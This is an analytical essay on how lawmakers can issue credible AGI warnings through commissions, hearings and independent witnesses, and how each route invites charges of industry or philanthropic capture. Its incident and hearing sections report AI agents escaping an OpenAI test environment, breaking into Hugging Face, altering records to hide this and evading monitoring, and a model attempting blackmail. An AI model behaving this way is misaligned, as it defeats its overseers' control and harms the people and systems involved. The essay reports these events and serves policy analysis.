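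The unanimous signature is the most valuable part, as the earlier example of a suspicious senator shows. She again starts with a 20% belief that an AI system is dangerous. Suppose each party's half of a commission would endorse a true warning 90% of the time, but the Republican half would also endorse a false one 30% of the time and the Democratic half 40%. An endorsement from the Republican half alone would raise her belief to 43%, and one from the Democratic half alone would raise it to 36%. If the two halves err independently, both will endorse a true warning 81% of the time and a false one only 12% of the time, so a joint endorsement would raise her belief to 63%. If both rely on the same lab briefing and it misleads both, her belief would rise only to about 43%.

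Bipartisan membership doesn't keep out private interests either. President George W. Bush first chose Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, to chair the 9/11 Commission. Kissinger resigned within weeks rather than disclose the clients of his consulting firm. If he had stayed, critics could have asked whether each finding suited one of those clients.

### When commissions lead to reform

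Jordan Tama argues in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that commissions get their influence from political credibility, which comes from their independence, stature and bipartisan membership. He thinks technical knowledge usually matters less. A commission can therefore show that a proposal is acceptable to both parties, but it may be a poor way to find out how close AGI is. A panel of scientists chosen for their expertise is better suited to that question.

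Tama collected data on all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006, and studied eight terrorism commissions in detail. His statistical tests controlled for other possible influences on the outcome. Commissions that followed a disaster or a government scandal led to reform more often than "agenda commissions", which Congress or the executive branch sets up in calmer times to advance a policy. Executive-branch commissions had more effect than congressional ones, which take longer to appoint and tend to be more polarised. Narrow mandates worked better than broad ones because members could agree more easily.

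Two commissions that dealt with terrorism illustrate how a crisis can increase a commission's influence. The Hart-Rudman Commission had little effect before the attacks of September 11, 2001, but afterwards its work helped shape the Department of Homeland Security. The 9/11 Commission reported after the attacks had made the old arrangements unpopular, and its members campaigned hard for their proposals. Congress created the post of director of national intelligence less than five months after the report.

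A commission can also succeed when people distrust the reasons for creating it. Bush set up the Robb-Silberman Commission in 2004 to relieve the pressure over Iraq's missing weapons. Democrats objected that its mandate did not cover the White House's own use of intelligence, and the accusation that it protected Bush never went away. The New York Times suggested that the commission might as well not have published its report. Yet the White House pressed agencies to act on the commission's 74 proposals, and the FBI got a new national security branch, although its director had opposed the idea.

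A disaster creates pressure for reform whether or not anyone appoints a commission, and 51 cases is a small sample for separating several causes. But officials who had worked on the Justice Department and FBI changes told Tama in interviews that the changes would not have happened without the report. Other scholars credit commissions with less influence. Amy Zegart found that the government failed to carry out the vast majority of intelligence commissions' proposals in the decade before September 2001. Thomas Wolanin's older study of 99 commissions on all subjects found that the government acted on an important recommendation from roughly half, though it might have acted on some of those without a commission.

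### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through the defence authorisation law of August 2018. The chairs and senior opposition members of six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the Defense and Commerce departments chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, became chair. The other members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and Jason Matheny, whose Georgetown think tank depended on money from Open Philanthropy. This membership left the commission open to accusations of capture by both industry and philanthropy.

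In its final report of March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The commissioners wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026, and to keep American chipmaking at least two generations ahead of China's. Their evidence came from briefings, consultations and their own experience of the industry. They said little about general AI because they focused mostly on systems for particular tasks in intelligence, cyber defence and war. An official can cite the report as evidence that both parties took AI seriously before ChatGPT, but not that they expected AGI.

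The NSCAI did much of its early work in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked for its records and sued in September 2019. That December a federal judge ruled that the commission was an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to open its meetings to the public, and it began doing so the following month. By then it was well past halfway through its work. Public hearings give commissions credibility, so the NSCAI hurt its own credibility by resisting them until a court ordered it to comply.

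In October 2022, a year after the commission closed, CNBC reported that Schmidt and firms connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair, and that he had not disclosed them publicly. Walter Shaub, a former head of the federal ethics office, considered this a conflict of interest even if it was legal. Nobody showed that Schmidt had changed a recommendation to help one of his companies. But the commission had asked for a great deal of public spending on AI, so almost any investment in the field stood to gain.

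Congress wrote several of the NSCAI's proposals into later defence laws, and in 2022 it passed large subsidies for American chipmaking, which the commission had also urged. This was a good result by the standards of Tama's agenda commissions, though a chip shortage and the chipmakers' lobbying contributed more to the subsidies. The NSCAI had an easier task than officials who give AGI warnings, because most of what it proposed would have brought the companies money. Its record is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress would accept a bipartisan finding that the companies disliked.

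### The call for a "Manhattan Project"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is permanent, so it falls outside Tama's definition, which covers only temporary panels. Congress set it up in 2000 to report each year on how trade with China affects national security. The party leaders in the House and Senate each appoint three of its 12 members. The first recommendation in its November 2024 report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give AI equipment priority in defence procurement.

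This was the most prominent official statement about AGI up to that time. Unusually for an AGI warning, the commissioners were worried that China would get AGI first, rather than that AGI might escape human control, and they proposed building it faster.

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found very little evidence of such a race in the commission's report. He also pointed out technical errors in its account of AI and noted that Helberg's employer sells AI to the government. Some Chinese developers did want AGI, and the founder of DeepSeek had said so in interviews. That does not establish that the Chinese state had a crash programme to build it, which is what would have justified an American one.

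A commission's bipartisan membership did not protect it from these objections. Party leaders each appoint three members, and those members can agree on a claim about China without testing it, because being tough on China is popular in both parties. Appointees from both parties were therefore likely to make the same mistake. The technical errors did more damage than they would have in a senator's speech, because people expect a commission with its own research staff to have checked its claims.

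Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses Energy Department laboratories and data to speed up science with AI, and in his order he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The link to the commission's report is weak, because the order came a year later and its stated aim was scientific discovery rather than AGI. Helberg became a senior State Department official.

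Schmidt was an unexpected critic of the idea. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that an American race for superintelligence would alarm China and invite sabotage. Schmidt and Wang both had money in AI and might have expected to gain from a huge government programme, so their opposition was closer to a statement against interest than anything in the commission's report.

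### The Gladstone report

In November 2022 the State Department hired Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed government staff on AI, to study the risks of advanced AI. The contract was worth $250,000, about a sixtieth of what the 9/11 Commission cost. The authors, Jeremie Harris, Edouard Harris and Mark Beall, spent more than a year on the study and spoke to over 200 people, including government employees, outside experts and staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2024 they published a plan that called the worst dangers an "extinction-level threat to the human species".

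The study proposed a new federal agency and a limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model. Below that limit, developers of the most advanced systems would still need the government's permission to train and release them. The study also suggested that the government consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violations.

In the interviews, some lab employees told the authors in confidence that they thought their employers' safety measures were inadequate. A lab would probably have left this out of its own report. But readers did not know who these employees were or how the authors had chosen them. People who worry about AI are more likely to agree to such interviews, so the 200 conversations cannot show how common that worry was inside the labs.

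A disclaimer on the first page of the Gladstone report stated that it did not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government. Many headlines still described the report as commissioned by the department, which was true but suggested more official support than it had. The department had paid for the work without adopting its conclusions. Critics can easily correct an official who cites the report as the government's position.

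Public funding also did not protect the report from a charge of philanthropic capture. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* described the report, RAND and the new AI safety institute as parts of a wider pattern of effective altruist influence on the government. Edouard Harris denied being an effective altruist. The Daily Beast replied that he had been active for years on LessWrong, a forum popular in the movement, and had collaborated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. It also suggested that the report had served as publicity for Americans for AI Safety, a new political action committee that Beall had left Gladstone to run.

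The evidence for this charge was uneven. Posting on a forum does not show that a person shares its most common opinions, and the article did not claim that a foundation had paid for the report. A better reason for doubt was that Beall went straight from writing an officially funded study to campaigning for strict regulation. Even so, public funding could not show whether the authors had believed in the danger before they started. The department could have addressed this at little cost by adding a sceptic to the team or publishing a critical review alongside the plan.

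Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the proposed limit on computing power. The government adopted neither the limit nor the licensing system. Dario Amodei's plan of November 2026 contained a similar government power, but nothing indicates that he got the idea from Gladstone.

### The proposals of late 2026

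Interest in a new body grew in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and gave up his equity to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, then wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. He asked for a Senate select committee that would start work with the new Congress and have members and leaders from both parties, the power to issue subpoenas, and a duty to recommend laws. Gallego argued that Congress could act without first settling expert disagreements, including those over "timelines or probabilities", so he did not ask his colleagues to accept Coxon's forecast.

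That approach may have appealed to sceptics. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted an unnamed senior House Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. But the lawmaker supported a select committee because it would spare other members' staff from having to learn the subject. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had privately suggested one for the House, though some members feared it would take over their committees' work.

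*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called for a committee drawn from both chambers. The centre wanted it to address the automation of AI research, which could let AI systems improve their successors with little human help. In December, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan also asked for a joint committee, but one with "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight" (Slotkin, 2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. That precedent is awkward for anyone worried about capture, because the committee became known as a champion of the nuclear industry it was supposed to oversee. Congress abolished it in 1977.

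In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Zoë Baird (2026), a former Commerce Department adviser, made the proposal closest to a traditional commission. She urged Congress to set up a bipartisan body and give it six months to produce a first report. Its members would include congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts and representatives of the public interest and the private sector, including AI developers. They would consider what the federal government should do, what AI developers and users should be responsible for, how to share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. By Tama's findings, this mandate is too broad, and the members would find it hard to agree unanimously on all four questions in six months.

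Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, so her proposal and the joint committee idea come from the same think tank. Republicans have little reason to treat them as two independent endorsements. A Republican co-sponsor would help either idea more than further articles from the center.

None of these bodies existed in early December 2026. Senate Democrats were still debating how to proceed in late November, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026), and Slotkin was still arguing for her committee on December 7. The groups that members of Congress had formed were weaker or less bipartisan. Two Democrats and a Republican were launching a House caucus on AI safety, but a caucus is informal and cannot compel testimony. House Democrats had announced their own AI commission a year earlier, and Route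 Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025) lists only Democrats as its co-chairs.

Each body's chances depend partly on how Congress would have to create it. A law setting up a commission needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) notes that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Congress could still attach a commission to a defence bill, as it did with the NSCAI. A Senate select committee needs only the Senate's approval, but opponents can delay a vote unless 60 senators agree to hold one, and Democrats expected to have at most 56 seats.

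They would therefore need Republican support, and some Democrats were not making that support easier to get. In a letter of November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked the two candidates for Democratic leader to consider a select committee, which he said could help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). An opponent could quote that line against any warning the committee later gave. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had asked for a bipartisan committee in September, saying that Congress was struggling to keep pace with AI, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

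A select committee would also be more exposed than a commission to one kind of capture accusation, because all its members run for office and need donations. Newsweek quotes Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, making this point about Congress as a whole: "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." Commissioners who hold no elected office do not depend on campaign money, though they may have investments instead, as the NSCAI showed.

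### Whether AI developers should have seats

The main argument for including developers on a commission is that they know what their unreleased models can do. Without them, the commission would spend months asking for briefings. Members from the companies would also have to defend their claims to colleagues who could question them at every meeting, whereas a lobbyist can make a claim in private and leave. A report signed by rival labs and their critics would be hard to dismiss as the work of one side. The companies might also resist the resulting law less.

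Baird adds that industries do not normally warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe, and concludes that the debate over whether government should act ought to be over. Baird treats the labs' warnings as statements against their own interest, which David Sacks disputes. If the labs sat on the commission, Sacks could reply that the companies asked for rules and then helped to write them.

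A commission's influence depends heavily on unanimity, so each member has something close to a veto. A lab executive who refused to sign could turn a unanimous finding into a divided one, and colleagues would soften a recommendation to avoid that. Smaller developers and makers of open models would also have a fair claim to seats, since new rules might hurt them most, but each seat given to a company adds another possible veto.

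A commission can draw on the labs' knowledge without giving them seats. The 9/11 Commission got the information it needed from the White House, the CIA and the airlines through documents, interviews and sworn testimony. An AI commission with subpoena power could do the same and ask CAISI to check the technical claims. The labs would have less influence over the wording, which is the purpose of the arrangement. If Congress seats them anyway, it could at least require public disclosure of members' investments, which the NSCAI lacked, and bar members from the labs from voting on rules for their own industry.

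### The cost of waiting

A commission takes time, and people who oppose a decision can use one to postpone it. When John McCain proposed a commission on the financial crisis in 2008, Barack Obama called the idea "the oldest Washington stunt in the book". The NSCAI published its final report about 31 months after the law that created it. The technology changed considerably in that time, as OpenAI released both GPT-2 and GPT-3.

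If the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow about 2.4-fold in the six months Baird allows and about 19-fold in the 20 months the 9/11 Commission took. Six months is tolerable if the commission studies who should have which powers, since that question changes slowly. If it tried to describe the latest models, its description would be out of date by the time it reported.

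Her historical examples do not show that a commission can work so quickly. She mentions the one that reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War, but Zegart's finding about unfulfilled proposals covers that period. Her six-month example is a task force on intelligence sharing that the Markle Foundation convened in 2002, when she was its chief executive. She reports that agencies began adopting its advice before the 9/11 Commission absorbed it. But it was a private foundation's project, and a similar project on AI today would draw accusations of philanthropic capture.

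Haste does harm too, as the hurried estimate of Iraq's weapons showed, and a rushed AI commission would have to rely more on whatever the labs gave it. The delay might also make little difference in practice, because Trump's opposition may keep Congress from passing strict rules in the first half of 2027 anyway. A commission could use that time to agree on proposals for Congress to take up if an accident or scandal changed the politics. Hart-Rudman's proposals proved useful in this way.

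Baird wants Congress to immediately require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the labs, without waiting for the commission's report. Reviewers who started now could also give the commission evidence that the companies had not selected. She hoped work would begin in time for the new Congress to act by spring, but no commission was in place in early December, so a six-month report could not appear before June 2027.

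## Witnesses without company ties in hearings and briefings

A committee chair can arrange a hearing within days and largely decide who speaks, whereas a commission needs a law or a vote. An official who wants to give an AGI warning without vouching for a lab can call witnesses who don't work for one. The warning then rests on the witness's judgement instead of the lab's, although the witness may still have got the facts from the lab.

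### What different witnesses can know

Academics can say whether a company's claim fits the published research, and most of them would keep their jobs if the company failed. But they rarely see unreleased models, and many have taken industry money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that big technology companies had funded more than half of the computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding could be traced.

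Former employees know what people inside a lab believe and how carefully they work. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and listeners may wonder whether they hold a grudge or still own shares in the company. Private evaluators, which test models for dangerous abilities, have more recent evidence, but they need the lab's permission to collect it.

Witnesses with no background in AI can describe what it might damage, such as a poorly defended water utility, or explain who would have to pay. Labs do not control that knowledge, so these witnesses are unlikely to share a lab's mistakes. They cannot, however, judge a forecast of AGI.

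### Hearings from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, alongside two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, said he had decided the country needed "some kind of regulatory agency", according to the hearing record on govinfo. He wanted it to research countermeasures against AI that escapes human control. The professors gave him support from outside the industry, but he heard them together with Amodei, so a critic could credit either the professors or Amodei with persuading him.

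The same subcommittee called no current lab employees in September 2024. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, among the witnesses. Toner testified that the leading companies treated AGI as "an entirely serious goal", which an insider is well placed to know. TIME reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said such witnesses "don't have quite the vested interest in painting that rosy picture" that executives have. But Toner had once worked for Open Philanthropy, which also funded her Georgetown think tank, so a critic could have accused her of philanthropic capture instead.

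A company witness can face both charges at once. In June 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told the House committee on competition with China that very powerful AI might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. thezvi recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Representative Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, given that key staff had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration. Clark answered that the company's goal was to "win the race" and make reliable technology, but he said nothing about the funding. Some of the most searching questions about AGI that day drew on Anthropic's own published experiments, including one in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer.

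### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI, whose monitoring had missed it, accepted responsibility on July 21. About 700 agents took part, and some altered records to hide what they had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

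Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in to its systems, and it later published a technical account with evidence from them. The case is therefore a partial exception to the claim in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) that the public knew about that summer's hacking failures only because the companies had chosen to reveal them. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its head had accused others of seeking regulatory capture, so it was unlikely to join a campaign to exaggerate the danger. An official could cite the break-in without relying on OpenAI's account, whereas citing the Anthropic cyberattack report that alarmed Chris Murphy had meant relying on Anthropic.

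It was harder to establish what happened inside OpenAI. The company asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the investigators as Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts but limited them to events between July 7 and July 13. Redwood Research's copy of the report says that OpenAI's redactions removed important information, and that the two sides could not agree on how to describe that information. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in places after feedback from the company.

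Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They wanted a federal investigator with the power to demand documents and testimony, like the board that investigates plane crashes.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

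On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic after four months. He wrote that the people building AI believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

Coxon gave up Anthropic equity that Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thought was probably worth millions of dollars. He may have given up only a promise of shares, since technology companies often give employees none until they have worked there for a year. Either way, he lost a large sum by leaving, which makes it hard to argue that he spoke for money.

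Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, Solender reported. Most were Democrats. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had asked Clark about AI systems doing their own research, wanted "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" instead. A House member who was the top Democrat on a committee thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make extreme predictions usually lose their credibility.

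That lawmaker did not question Coxon's honesty. Giving up equity is evidence that a person means what he says, but he can still be wrong. A listener who finds the prediction absurd may trust the speaker's judgement less.

### Senator Sanders's briefing

The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues from both parties to a private briefing on September 16. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the speakers would be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk; and Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026) noted in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. The announcements did not name the senators who planned to attend.

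Leaving out the labs protected Sanders from the charge of repeating their sales talk. But he already favoured a pause in AI development, and all three speakers had publicly worried about AI for years. A senator who knew this would have expected them to give a warning whether or not the recent news justified one. The same problem arises when a lab often gives false warnings. Adding an academic who doubted the danger would have made the panel more informative, especially if they had agreed that the July incident was serious.

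Because the briefing was private, senators could ask basic questions without embarrassment. But the public could not hear how the speakers answered objections, so the briefing could do little to persuade anyone outside the room.

### The hearing of September 30

Two weeks later, Hawley and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, held a public hearing as leaders of a Senate homeland security subcommittee. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists five witnesses: Chris Painter, METR's president; Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests AI for deceptive behaviour; Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit.

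Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday, five days before the hearing (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Without Altman there, nobody from OpenAI could correct the witnesses or answer them under oath.

Painter said in his written statement that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had "actually observed from AI systems" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). At the hearing he kept largely to the July incident. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined an unauthorised message board. This account was narrower than an AGI warning and easier to defend, though the figures came from OpenAI's records.

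Hobbhahn said labs might build fully automated AI researchers within two years. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He feared that people would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing. He presented the 50% figure as a personal guess, which was fair because no test measures that probability.

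Gaudette's evidence came from outside the labs. He told senators how an attacker had used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI system pointed the attacker towards the control network and tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords. He thought AI was mainly making familiar attacks faster and easier. A senator could accept this, and conclude that small utilities needed help, without believing that AGI was near.

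The senators mostly argued about China. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Joni Ernst, who had signed the earlier letter about Anthropic's cyberattack report: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of that concern. Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked in its economy. None of the five witnesses had been called as an expert on China, so the panel was poorly equipped to settle the senators' main disagreement.

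They also disagreed about remedies. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their agents cause, Kim said voluntary commitments were not enough, and Blumenthal promoted a bill for government testing. Ohm thought existing law might already cover some of the harm, but recommended strict liability for AI developers, who would then have to pay even if nobody could prove they had been careless.

### A test for capture

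Kokotajlo also answered the accusation of capture directly. He wanted the government to make the largest labs use less of their computing power to automate AI research. If they really slowed down, he said, people could tell that it was "not regulatory capture or safetywashing" because progress towards automation would fall below its previous trend.

A visible slowdown would show that the companies were not just talking, but it would not rule out capture. Firms in a cartel also restrict output, and they profit from it if newcomers face the same limit. Judging whether capture had occurred would also require knowing whether the rule had protected the leading labs from competitors. Only the labs have the internal research figures needed to measure the trend, so the government would have to be able to inspect them.

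### The New York City Council

On October 5 the New York City Council heard from Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Coxon came voluntarily, while the council had subpoenaed the other two, which it rarely does. The hearing was for all 51 members, who were considering a package of AI bills from their speaker, Julie Menin.

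Coxon said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also testified, and none could say how large the risk was.

In New York, people who had given up lab jobs gave the frightening numbers, while the companies were vague. This weakens the theory that companies warn of catastrophe to sell their products, but it doesn't disprove it. A company's representative has good reason to avoid giving a number to legislators who are deciding how to regulate the company, and a lab may talk differently to investors or to Congress.

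A subpoena makes a witness slightly more credible, because it is harder to accuse him of seeking attention when the law required him to appear. But Kokotajlo had voluntarily given much the same testimony five days earlier, so the subpoena did little for his credibility.

### How independent the witnesses were

The table covers the speakers at the two Washington events who addressed the behaviour of advanced AI or the risk of losing control of it.

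| Speaker | Current employer and its money | Earlier employers | Ties to labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Retired from the University of Toronto | Google, until 2023 | Google bought his company in 2013 |
| Max Tegmark | MIT; his institute's largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency founder | Universities | Jaan Tallinn, another founder of the institute, invested in Anthropic |
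| Ajeya Cotra | METR, funded mainly by donations | Open Philanthropy | Investigated OpenAI at its request, using transcripts it supplied |
| Chris Painter | METR | The Pentagon's AI centre, as a fellow; earlier work in medicine and biotechnology | METR uses model access and free computing credit from labs |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Apollo Research, which sells AI safety products | Epoch AI | Apollo has done joint research with OpenAI |
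| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit | OpenAI, until 2024 | Risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity when he left |

Kokotajlo put his equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. The company soon dropped its threat to take back former employees' shares, so he may not have lost any money. He didn't know the company would do this when he refused, which is what matters for judging his sincerity.

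Two of the five Senate witnesses were directly connected through Apollo Research, where Kokotajlo sits on the board. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant to the group. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It cited growing market demand and set up a team to build safety products, starting with a tool for monitoring AI agents.

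Hobbhahn asked the Senate to require evaluation during AI development and to strengthen monitoring, both of which could bring Apollo more business. Dan Hendrycks had faced the same objection over his shares in Gray Swan and gave them up. No Senate rule required Hobbhahn to mention Apollo's commercial interest. That interest doesn't make his recommendations wrong, but he could have disclosed it in a sentence. Gaudette's employer also sells protection against the attacks he described.

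METR is more careful about money. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier lab employees. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute, and funds connected to effective altruism. But it accepts a large amount of free access to the labs' models.

The witnesses also relied on labs for facts. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cited Anthropic's figure that Claude was leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development. When Gallego asked how long it would be before AI reasoned in ways humans cannot read, Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months", referring to research on an OpenAI model. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI had allowed METR to investigate only one incident and had given it six days on the premises. Disclosing those limits made the testimony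 more trustworthy, because the senators could see how much the investigators might have missed.

### How the charge moved to the funders

On September 12, Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators such as METR work inside them. Within four days, critics were attacking METR's independence. Bass (2026) claimed that the foundation Good Ventures held more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and that the foundation's money made METR dependent on Anthropic's success. He wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

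That is literally false if METR's account of its funding is correct, and Bass gave no example of a finding that METR had softened. His theory is also hard to test, because he could treat any METR report as confirming it: a mild one would protect Anthropic's share price, and an alarming one would advertise its models. He counted Coxon as part of the same network, even though Coxon had quit and given up his equity.

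In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes a stronger case. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. He also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had funded. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run that foundation, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges admits that he cannot prove the foundation meant the RAND money for METR. He also objects that METR has about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end its access at any time, and neither objection depends on anyone's motives.

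In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the equity condition more easily than the operational one, since it cannot examine unreleased models without a lab's help. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools but kept the right to require some redactions.

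In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extended the criticism in November to the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of twelve groups that had published conditions for such arrangements. He argued that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would react if an oil-funded charity paid the inspectors of BP and Shell.

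Comparing METR to an oil-funded inspector is fair as far as appearances go. But such an inspector would raise suspicion by finding little pollution, and METR's best-known report described a serious failure at a leading lab. Critics of philanthropic capture expect a bias towards alarm, so showing that a witness is free of industry influence may not reassure them at all.

### Whether unaffiliated researchers are equally worried

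In October, Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI, argued that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside. His main evidence was a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. According to Alexander, 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

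This is good evidence against the idea that labs invented the fear. It is weaker evidence on whether outsiders are as worried as lab employees, which would require asking those employees the same questions. A researcher who says 10% is much less worried than Coxon, who thinks loss of control is more likely than not, or Kokotajlo, who according to Alexander puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

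Surveys like this one may also attract people who already worry about AI. Grace's group, AI Impacts, invited researchers to its 2023 survey, and only about 15% responded. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy, so a determined critic could also accuse the survey of philanthropic capture. Publishing the questions and the response rate answers that accusation better than defending the funder, because readers can then judge the method themselves.

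Alexander's other examples are mixed. He counts Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade before he left to speak about the danger. Bengio is more clearly unaffiliated. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both of them, is not worried, but he runs an AI company and so has his own interest in people thinking AI is safe.

Alexander also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. He therefore probably didn't invent the worry to sell a product, though he could still use a sincere belief to his advantage. But he was discussing it with people in the small AI safety movement, whose influence critics of philanthropic capture object to.

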